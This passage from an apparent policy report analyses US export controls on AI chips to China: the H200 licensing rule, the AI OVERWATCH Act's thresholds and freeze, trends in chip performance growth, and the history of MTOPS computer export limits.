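One condition applies to buyers that rent out computing power. Unless BIS agrees, neither they nor their customers may share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition prohibits them from publishing the weights of a model they trained on rented H200s, a case BIS did not discuss.

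The rule is also stricter about Chinese companies abroad than at home. Alibaba can get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for an Alibaba data center in Malaysia.

### Whether controls should follow the technology

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the administration's main argument in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026): "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." He added that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of H20 sales had argued similarly in 2025 that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to build on Huawei's.

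Kessler had a point about the technology, since the H200's processor dates from 2022 and American companies had been installing Blackwell chips for about a year. But an H200 in a Chinese data center can train the same models as it could before Blackwell, and it is better than the H800 that BIS cut off in October 2023. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200's memory is 43% faster and its NVLink connections are more than twice as fast.

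The disagreement is therefore partly about what the controls are for. In 2023 BIS endorsed keeping as large a lead over China as possible. In January 2026 it wrote that the licence conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. A sale can meet this much weaker aim while shrinking the US lead.

The Institute for Progress, which had campaigned against H20 exports, estimated in late 2025 that without exports or smuggling, the AI chips made for the United States in 2026 would have 21 to 49 times the computing power of China's. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales to China could reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips do very fast and the H200 does not support.

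The January rule does restrict sales, so the lowest figure is too pessimistic a forecast of its effects. But the cap still allows China to buy a great deal of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Those would have the same total TPP as about 3.3 million H20s, or two and a half times the H20 order of early 2025.

### What China received in 2026

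Chinese demand was high at first. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for the coming year. To fill those orders within the cap, Nvidia would have had to ship more than 4 million in the US.

Washington approved sales of the H200 to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip because it wanted companies to depend less on US technology. AsiaOne reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months.

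The 10,000 H200s delivered were useful, at nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3, but they were tiny compared with what the companies had wanted. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have mattered far more, since they have about three times the total TPP of the H20s on order in early 2025.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At the H20's price of about $12,300, that would be about 195,000 chips, and it would be fewer at the H200's higher price. The sales figure therefore cannot include all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold some of them earlier, or may not yet have counted them as sales.

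On November 17 Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. The company also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At the start of December 2026 the H200 was still eligible for a licence, but Nvidia was not shipping any to China. Beijing's import policy had held back deliveries more than the American limits had.

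### Covered and restricted chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS can change a review policy at any time, as it did twice with the H20 and once with the H200. A group in Congress wants to take away part of that power by writing the limits into law. Banks introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on April 30, 2026, with Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and four others from both parties. In June, Representative Brian Mast proposed adding a nearly identical text to the annual defense bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

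The Act has two classes of chip. A "covered" chip needs a licence for export to China. This class includes everything in 3A090 meant for data centers, along with any data-center chip that exceeds the memory and interconnect limits BIS imposed by letter in 2025. At least 30 days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application and certifications, including that the sale will not harm the US lead over China in total installed computing power and that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly. Commerce would also have to explain how it dealt with any law that obliges companies to help those services.

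Mast's text adds that Congress can block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. This power is limited because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and the licence would come from the president's own administration.

A "restricted" chip is a covered chip that Commerce must refuse to license. It has either:

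- a TPP of 21,000 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more.

The first limit comes from the January rule. The second, on density, is new and falls between two generations of Nvidia chips. The H200 has a density of 19.4, while a B200 die, at roughly 800 square millimetres, has a density of about 22.5. The half-size Blackwell that fits inside BIS's limits has the same density as the B200, so it would be restricted under the Act. The MI325X is far below the density limit, at about 8.7, because AMD stacks its computing dies on top of other large logic dies and the rules count the area of every level.

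The density limit would not be enough by itself. Nvidia could slow the half-size Blackwell by 7%, to a TPP just under 16,800, which would bring its density below 21. The chip would still do more arithmetic than an H200. Nvidia used the same method for the L20.

### How the date clause works

The Act deals with this by adding a separate test for new products. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 is also restricted if it reaches any of the October 2023 limits for data-center chips. Commerce would have to refuse licences for all such chips, including the weaker ones that needed only a notification under the 2023 rules. For example, Nvidia's L40 would need a licence that Commerce could grant, because it was launched in 2022, but Commerce would have to refuse one for an identical card launched today.

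The 21,000 limit applies only to chips that were already on the market, so there would be no point in designing a new chip to fall just under it. The slowed half-size Blackwell would be a new product, so the 4,800 limit would apply instead. To stay out of the restricted class with a die of that size, it would need a TPP under 2,400, which means giving up 87% of its arithmetic speed.

Data-center chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 21,000 thus become a list that vendors cannot add to. It includes the A100, H100, H200 and MI325X, and will lose value as manufacturers stop making the older chips.

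The clause has two weak points. The Act does not define "first marketed", so it is unclear whether an H200 with different memory, or an old chip under a new name, would count as a new product. The clause also leaves out memory bandwidth. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and the B200's 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would be covered but not restricted, so Commerce could license it. For a single user, it could generate text up to twice as fast as the H20 and two-thirds faster than the H200. Nvidia built the H20 to exploit this kind of omission, although the new chip would at least need a licence.

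The Act keeps the January rule's TPP limit of 21,000, but its density limit, date clause and treatment of existing licences go well beyond the rule. Senator Jim Banks's office nevertheless says that the Act codifies the administration's current controls in the January rule. On the day it became law, the Act would cancel every licence that BIS has issued for covered chips to China, including those for the H200. Commerce would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after it had sent Congress a document called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy.

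### The freeze on the numbers

Under Mast's amendment, Commerce could not add or modify technical parameters until 24 months after it submits the strategy. After that, to make a change, it would have to consult Congress, update the strategy, find that the change does not harm national security and win a majority vote of the interagency committee that reviews export licences.

The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze is partly up to Commerce. An administration that wanted H200s sold would have a reason to finish quickly, because it could not license any until it did. If it submitted the strategy on March 1, 2027, it could stop refusing applications in mid-March, grant the first licences in mid-April, after the 30-day notice to Congress, and change the parameters from March 1, 2029. The strategy would take some work, because it has to cover China's chip production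 in fiscal years 2026 and 2027 and determine whether China would cut back that production if it could buy American chips, which is one of the main questions in the dispute over the H20 and H200.

The freeze mostly prevents Commerce from loosening the controls. If BIS raised the 4,800 limit in 3A090, chips between the old and new limits would still be covered, because the Act has its own copy of the 2023 numbers. If BIS lowered the limit, the newly listed data-center chips would be covered automatically, because the Act includes whatever is in 3A090. BIS could also refuse any licence. For at least two years, however, it could not move a chip out of the restricted class, however ordinary that chip had become, or formally add one by changing the limits.

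That is a long time in this market, where Nvidia has had new compliant chips ready within weeks of a rule. If a vendor found a gap like the one for memory bandwidth, Commerce would have to close it by refusing licences one at a time. But the sponsors have reason to distrust flexibility after the government reversed itself on the H20 and H200.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Supporters attached the Act to the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduced a news report that the Senate version would include the Act and two related bills. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The House passed its own defense bill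 the same month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the negotiators. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he backed the three chip bills for the first time on December 3. On the same day, his committee questioned Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and then returned. Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

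Better performance limits cannot solve smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to it because on paper it was not a Chinese company. Investigators are still trying to find out how many of those chips went to China.

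BIS had responded in November with its remote-access rule, which limits the total TPP that a data center abroad can offer to Chinese companies. Chipmakers cannot avoid that limit by redesigning their chips, because a customer who rents a larger number of slower chips reaches the same total.

The final defense bill seems to differ from the April and June texts. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months and a 30-day window in which Congress could block other licences. McGuire also gives 18 months. Mast's amendment sets no end date for the ban and requires Commerce to wait 24 months after the strategy before it can change the limits. The negotiators may have shortened that wait to 18 months or replaced it with a ban that expires.

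The difference could affect Nvidia's plans. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026 and the 18 months run from that day, Commerce could allow Blackwell sales from about June 2028. Under Mast's version, Commerce could not allow them before December 2028, even if it submitted the strategy on the first day. Faisal's account does not mention the density limit or the date clause. Without the date clause, a half-size Blackwell slowed by 7% could again become eligible for a licence.

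As of December 5, 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law. Congress had not passed the final defense bill either, though negotiators expected to release it within days. McGuire thought Congress would probably pass all three chip measures by the end of the year.

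## How fast chips outgrow a fixed threshold

Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would freeze the limits for at least two years. In the two years to late 2026, the TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose almost fourfold, from 36,000 for the B200 to 140,000 for its successor, Rubin. That was faster than the long-run trend. Estimates of the trend and forecasts of how soon a limit will be out of date both vary.

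### Measured growth

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center chips released up to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure of performance. Dense 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Memory bandwidth grew by only 23% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. When they kept only the best chip of each year, 16-bit speed grew by 69% a year, doubling every 1.32 years.

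Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a much lower rate for 16-bit speed: 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The rates differ partly because Epoch AI includes about 170 chips from many makers, including gaming cards and chips that few companies use, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include only the product line that does most of the world's AI work.

The other part comes from tensor cores. Epoch AI counts them separately from a chip's ordinary arithmetic units, so its 16-bit series lists the H100 at about 130 trillion operations per second, although the chip's tensor cores reach 989 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever speed is higher. TPP is also calculated from the higher speed, so a 36% growth rate is too low for predicting it.

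But the 62% includes some gains that Nvidia can't repeat. When the company introduced tensor cores in 2017, 16-bit speed rose about sixfold in a single generation, from the P100 to the V100. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for those years. The switch to 16-bit speeds adds another one-time gain.

A trend that starts with the V100 avoids both jumps. Between mid-2017 and late 2026, dense 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, from the V100's 125 trillion operations per second to the 4,000 trillion that Nvidia lists for Rubin, doubling about every 1.9 years. TPP rose 70-fold over the same period, from 2,000 to 140,000, doubling about every 1.5 years. So 1.43 years is close to the recent doubling time of TPP, though partly by luck. TPP has recently gained from very short number formats, which the 16-bit trend leaves out.

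The newest figures measure performance per dollar instead of speed per chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Because an annual rate hides these steps, a limit that looks adequate for two years can fall well behind when the next generation goes on sale.

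Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that chips will keep improving at the rates they measured. Much of the improvement came from shorter number formats and from putting several dies in one package, and they expect both to yield smaller gains in the future.

### The gap between the best chip and the best exportable chip

Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculated how far the rules hold China back. Nvidia's best chip in 2025, the B300, performs 14,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 14,000 × 4 = 56,000. That is 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 (2,368), the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 limits. The ratio fell to 3.54 once the United States decided to allow the H200, which has a TPP of 15,824.

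They found the same gap of 3.54 under the October 2022 rule. The gaps match because the best chip Nvidia made to comply with that rule, the H800, uses the same processor design as the H200 and has the same TPP.

The two policies differ more than the equal figures suggest. The 2022 rule did not cap the TPP of chips with slow links, and the H800 was the fastest such chip only because BIS closed that loophole before Nvidia released Blackwell. If the rule had lasted, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower links, and the ratio of the best American chip's TPP to that of the best chip sold to China would have been close to 1. The January 2026 policy does cap TPP, so the ratio grows with each new generation of American chips.

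The calculation covers only Nvidia's products. AMD's MI325X, with its TPP of 20,919, brings the gap with the B300 down to 2.7. The gap also depends on what the buyer needs:

| B300 compared with | TPP | TPP per dollar | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 times | 5.16 times | 2.0 times |
| H200 | 3.54 times | 2.57 times | 1.7 times |

*The first two columns of figures are from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The third uses a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s for the B300.*

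With the H20, Chinese companies were therefore much further behind in training than in text generation. The gap is smaller per dollar than per chip because the B300 costs more.

These comparisons predate Rubin, which went on sale in the second half of 2026. Its TPP of 140,000 is 8.8 times the H200's and 59 times the H20's.

### Two formulas

If the limit stays the same, the best exportable chip stays about the same too, while the best American chip keeps improving. With a doubling time of *d* years, the gap after *t* years is:

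gap after *t* years = present gap × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Starting from 3.54 with a doubling time of 1.43 years, the gap after two years is 3.54 × 2^(2/1.43), or about 9.3.

A second formula estimates how long a line of products will take to reach a limit:

time to reach the limit = *d* × log₂(limit ÷ present performance)

The V100 had a TPP of 2,000, so chips of its class needed log₂(4,800 ÷ 2,000) = 1.26 doublings to reach the main limit of 4,800 in 3A090. At 1.43 years per doubling, that takes 1.8 years.

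| Growth estimate | Doubling time (years) | A gap of 3.54 after two years | Time from the V100's TPP to 4,800 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best chip of each year | 1.32 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all 102 chips | 1.43 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, without tensor cores | 2.3 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Nvidia's launch dates provide one check on the last column. Nvidia released the V100 in June 2017, so at the 1.43-year rate, a chip would have passed the limit by spring 2019. The first to pass it was the A100 in May 2020, almost exactly when expected at the 2.3-year rate. One launch is too little evidence to prefer that rate, especially as it leaves out the tensor cores that took the A100 over the limit. The faster rate was wrong here mainly because Nvidia releases a new top design only about every two years, and none was due in 2019.

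The first formula, by contrast, has underestimated how fast the gap grows. It predicts a gap of 9.3 two years after the B300, but Rubin had already raised the gap to 8.8 after little more than one year.

The second formula is also sensitive to the choice of product. The TPP of Nvidia's small, low-power server card roughly doubled between 2018 and 2023, from 1,040 (the T4) to 1,940 (the L4). At that pace, the L4's successors would take about 6.5 years to reach 4,800. With a doubling time of 1.43 years, they would take less than two. The growth rate of the best chips is the right one for estimating the gap, but using it to predict when ordinary products will reach a limit can give a badly wrong date. Gaming cards are even harder to predict, because their TPP rose by 64% in one recent generation and 15% in the next.

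If past trends continue, limits on memory bandwidth should last longer than limits on TPP. Chips with half the permitted bandwidth would take 3.4 years to reach the limit, compared with 1.4 years for chips with half the permitted TPP. But Rubin has also exceeded the bandwidth trend, with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth that the B200 had two years earlier.

### Number formats, packaging and manufacturing

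TPP can rise much faster than a chip's usefulness for a particular job. The table compares each chip's TPP with the score it would have if the rules counted only 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Score on 16-bit speed alone | TPP | Compute dies | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 1 | about 2,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 1 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2 | 8,000 |
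| B300 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 2 | 19,200 |

Up to and including the B200, each Nvidia data-center chip had the same TPP whether it was calculated from 16-bit speed or from speed in a shorter format. The B300 is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 56% higher than the B200's, although it is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin is more than twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Its TPP is 8.8 times the H200's, but its 16-bit speed is 4.0 times the H200's.

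How much of the extra TPP is real progress depends on the task. Many developers run trained models in 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia advertises Rubin's 4-bit speed for training too. But shorter numbers are less precise, so developers can't use them for everything. The gain from shortening numbers is also limited, because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

Still, TPP removes most of the exaggeration in the industry's own comparisons. Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss "Huang's law", the claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, that the company's chips became 1,000 times faster in eight years. The figure comes from comparing a 2016 chip's 16-bit speed, 19 trillion operations per second, with a B200's 4-bit speed with sparsity, 20,000 trillion. The same two chips have TPPs of 304 and 36,000, a factor of 118. Multiplying by bit length and using dense speeds accounts for nearly all of the gap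 between 1,000 and 118. TPP overstates the improvement only when a chip runs a short format faster than its bit length would suggest, as the B300 and Rubin do.

This also affects the newest US limit, the 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule of November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count as one under the rule. The limit allows 758 H200s but only 85 Rubins, little more than one of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. Together, the 85 Rubins have less than half the 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth of the 758 H200s. For a customer who works mostly with 16-bit numbers, the fixed limit therefore becomes stricter as data centers install newer chips.

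Packaging also raises TPP. Since a single die can't grow much further, designers now join several dies and sell them as one chip. Each of the B200's two dies has only 14% more TPP than the H200's single die, so most of the B200's advantage comes from the second die. Two H200s together have 88% of a B200's TPP.

Joining the dies helps because data moves between them much faster than between separate chips. But the gap per chip exaggerates the disadvantage of a buyer who can afford more chips and the electricity to run them. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum size of a die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Some of that area will hold memory, but there will also be room for more compute dies, so TPP per chip could keep rising even if transistors stopped improving.

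A second die has little effect on performance density, which rises with better designs and finer manufacturing. The density limits start to apply at a TPP of 1,600, so at a given density, the smallest data-center chip they cover has an area of 1,600 divided by that density. This area is about 265 square millimetres at the A100's density of 6.0, 82 at the H100's density, and 46 at the B300's density of roughly 35.

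Finer manufacturing accounts for only part of the increase in performance density. The H100 has about 50% more transistors per square millimetre than the A100 but more than three times the performance density, so most of the increase came from the design. Current AI designs easily exceed the density limit of 5.92 unless the vendor slows them down, so the deciding threshold for a data-center chip running at full speed is now a TPP of 1,600.

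The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) describes the H200 as having nine times more processing power than the US thresholds allow, and the Institute for Progress puts it at almost 10 times the thresholds. Both figures may be based on the 1,600 TPP limit, since the H200 has 9.9 times that limit but only 3.3 times the better-known limit of 4,800.

### When an unchanged limit needs revising

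As chips improve, an unchanged limit leaves buyers in China with chips that are further behind the best American ones. Whether that is a problem depends on the aim of the controls, since a government that wants the largest possible lead would intend this result. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. To keep up, a developer whose chips never improve would need five times as many chips every year, or would have to run them for longer. If its chips improved by 62% a year, it would need about three times as many.

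Under the older sliding-scale policy, by contrast, the limit would rise with every generation of chips. The argument for keeping Chinese developers on American technology also supports raising it each generation. The H200 was one generation behind in January 2026 and is two behind now, so it is a less attractive alternative to Chinese chips than it was when BIS wrote the rule.

A third possible aim is to sell China nothing much better than it can make for itself. The limit would then depend on Huawei's progress, not Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 limit and more than three times the H20's TPP. By this standard BIS could have raised the limit for individual chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make far fewer chips than Nvidia, so large American sales could still add a great deal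 to China's total computing power.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap created by export controls will last. They note that Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading to rivals during the industrial revolution, and that controls give Chinese companies an incentive to develop their own chips. But forecasts for the next year or so show the gap widening. In late 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations expected the best American chips to go from five times the TPP of Huawei's best to 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI, with newer information, puts the gap at about 7 times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027. Both forecasts rely on what the companies say they will build, and part of the increase comes from the 4-bit speeds and larger packages that inflate Nvidia's TPP. Still, they suggest that Huawei won't catch up soon enough to make the American limits irrelevant during a two-year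 freeze.

An unchanged limit also catches more ordinary products over time, which makes the controls more burdensome whatever their aim. Companies file more paperwork, lose sales, or design slower versions of products that few people would consider strategic. The case for revision is strong if the newly covered products are of little use for large-scale AI. Even then, an exemption for those products, like the one BIS gave most gaming cards in 2023, is more precise than raising the TPP limit, which also frees data-center chips with the same TPP.

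It is harder to justify lifting controls on a chip only because it has become common, since it is as useful for training as it ever was. The better argument is that controls on widely sold products are hard to enforce, as gaming cards show, and officials who try have less time for more important chips.

Better software, by contrast, makes chips below the limit more useful. Epoch AI reports that the choice of software for running a model can change a chip's actual speed more than tenfold. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, found that early Rubin systems delivered five times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, a Blackwell system, when running DeepSeek's R1 model. Rubin's lead would have been larger against the GB200's results from early 2025, because the GB200 has improved since then.

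If the United States wants to keep China below some absolute level of AI capability, such as the ability to train a model that could help design weapons, software progress is a reason to lower the limit. But a lower limit would not affect the chips that Chinese companies already own, which benefit from new software as much as new chips do.

If the aim is a lead over China, the case for lowering the limit is weaker, because American developers can use most of the same improvements on faster chips. The exception is software that makes up for a weakness specific to the exportable chips. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's slow links, and a developer with full-speed H100s would have gained less from doing so. If enough such work succeeds, a chip's real disadvantage can shrink while the gap in TPP stays the same or grows. BIS would then have to judge the limit by how well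 developers can train and run models on the chips below it, which the chips' specifications don't show.

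## What happened to earlier thresholds for computers

Technology also overtook earlier US limits on computer exports. Between 1991 and 2002 the government raised the main limit almost a thousandfold, and in 2006 it replaced the unit of measurement.

### From named machines to MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the sale of nearly every computer to communist countries. By then companies were making millions of personal computers, far too many to track, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports of the fastest computers, about ten models that they listed by name.

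*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how a numerical threshold replaced the list. Commerce's first proposal, in December 1988, defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform 160 million floating-point operations per second. That was the peak speed of the Cray-1, a well-known supercomputer, much as BIS's later limits matched the A100.

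In 1991 the two countries settled on 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS was the unit for a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP). Like TPP, CTP is a theoretical peak that depends only on the hardware. It combines the speeds of all the processors in a computer after multiplying each speed by a factor for bit length:

factor = 1/3 + bit length / 96

A 16-bit operation counts half as much as a 64-bit one under composite theoretical performance (CTP), and a quarter as much under total processing performance (TPP). A processor that performs four 16-bit operations in the time it takes to perform one 64-bit operation therefore has the same TPP in either format, but twice the CTP with 16-bit operations.

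In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers. The administration stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers in August 2000. The table shows the civilian limit.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Compared with the previous limit |
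|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

*The first two figures are the general definition of a supercomputer, from before the tiers existed.*

The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. Two presidents then raised it in five steps over 30 months, to 27 times that level.

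### Why the limit kept rising

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. Ordinary products kept reaching the thresholds. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was building desktop workstations that exceeded it.

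Officials based the August 2000 increase on the computers that manufacturers expected to sell soon. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that the fastest mass-market processor at the time scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell one with 6,100 MTOPS that fall. A server with four of them would score about 24,000, 20% over the existing limit of 20,000. Manufacturers also expected an eight-processor machine with 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, so the government set the new limit just above that, at 28,000, and raised it again five months later.

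The last increase followed Intel's Itanium processor. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives a rating of 6,500 MTOPS for a single Itanium and 190,000 for a server with 32 of them, more than twice the limit of 85,000. Unisys was producing such a server by May 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the limit in force until 1999.

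Buyers could also get around the limit by connecting machines below it. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit the government set more than a year later. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". BIS added performance density in 2023 to deal with the same problem in AI chips.

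However, a cluster was not always a good substitute for a large computer. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data by hand.

### A test with two lines

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted a better method than waiting for the next product to reach the limit. They started from three premises: some important military problems need powerful computers, some countries of concern can work on those problems, and governments can control the computers in practice. If any premise is false, the control has no purpose or doesn't work.

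Goodman and colleagues derived a lower and an upper line from these premises. The lower line is the computing power that export controls cannot keep from a country of concern. It is set by the fastest machine sold too widely to control or the fastest the country can get from its own or other uncontrolled sources, whichever is faster. A machine is hard to control if it is small and cheap, sells in large numbers through many resellers, or can be upgraded without the maker's help. They assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after launch. They put the lower line at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

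The upper line is the computing power that important military uses require. It is based on specialists' answers about the smallest computer on which their work would still be useful, which was often much smaller than the one they had. Many research uses, including some kinds of radar processing, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of operational uses, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000.

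An export threshold is defensible if it is high enough to leave out computers the government can't control and low enough to cover those needed for military uses it could hinder. A lower threshold wastes government effort and burdens sellers for no benefit, while a higher one gives up the chance to hinder those military uses. In 1995 the defensible range was about 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), and the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers.

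The lower line rises as computers improve, while the computing needed for a particular military task tends to fall as algorithms improve. Once the lower line passes what a task needs, export controls can no longer deny anyone the computing for it. The government then has to stop citing that task as a reason for the control and raise the limit towards what the next, more demanding task needs. If the lower line passes every important use, no limit is defensible. New uses that need more computing can make a limit defensible again, so the test doesn't imply that controls must eventually end.

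The study forecast that the lower line would pass the 7,000 group by 1997 and the 10,000 group by 2000, and it recommended a review at least every 12 months. The government left the limit at 7,000 until July 1999.

The test's weakness is in deciding which computers are uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for vague criteria and for giving no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also didn't assess what China or Russia could do with the machines, because the government had too little data. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the study's lower figure.

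The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, said events had proved the study right because computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. The study had put the lower line at twice that level in 1995, so the forecast was easy to meet. GAO found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Both claims could be true, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market and had to follow US rules wherever they sold.

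In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise and found controls still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding uses that strongly met all three premises. Many military uses needed powerful computers, but few were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible to do well on machines that country could get anyway.

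### The 1998 defense authorization act

Soon after the limits rose in 1996, 17 American computers were illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. In 1997, a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute. That November, Congress put a limit into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998.

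The act, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces with its later amendments, kept the licence limit and added a notification requirement for China, Russia and the other third-tier countries. Exporters had to tell Commerce about each planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and if any of five agencies objected within 10 days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

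The president could raise the notification level without a vote in Congress, but first had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security.

The president could raise the licence limit immediately, but a new notification level took six months to come into force. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. During those months, a company could sell China a four-processor server rated at 24,000 MTOPS without a licence, but still had to notify Commerce and wait 10 days. The government had justified the increase by pointing to products due within the same six months.

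The delivery checks also fell behind. China decided when American officials could visit, and in January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

In May 2000, ten senators introduced *S. 2539*, a bill to cut the waiting period for changing computer thresholds from 180 days to 30. Congress set it at 60 days that October. Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would make Commerce wait 24 months before changing any parameters.

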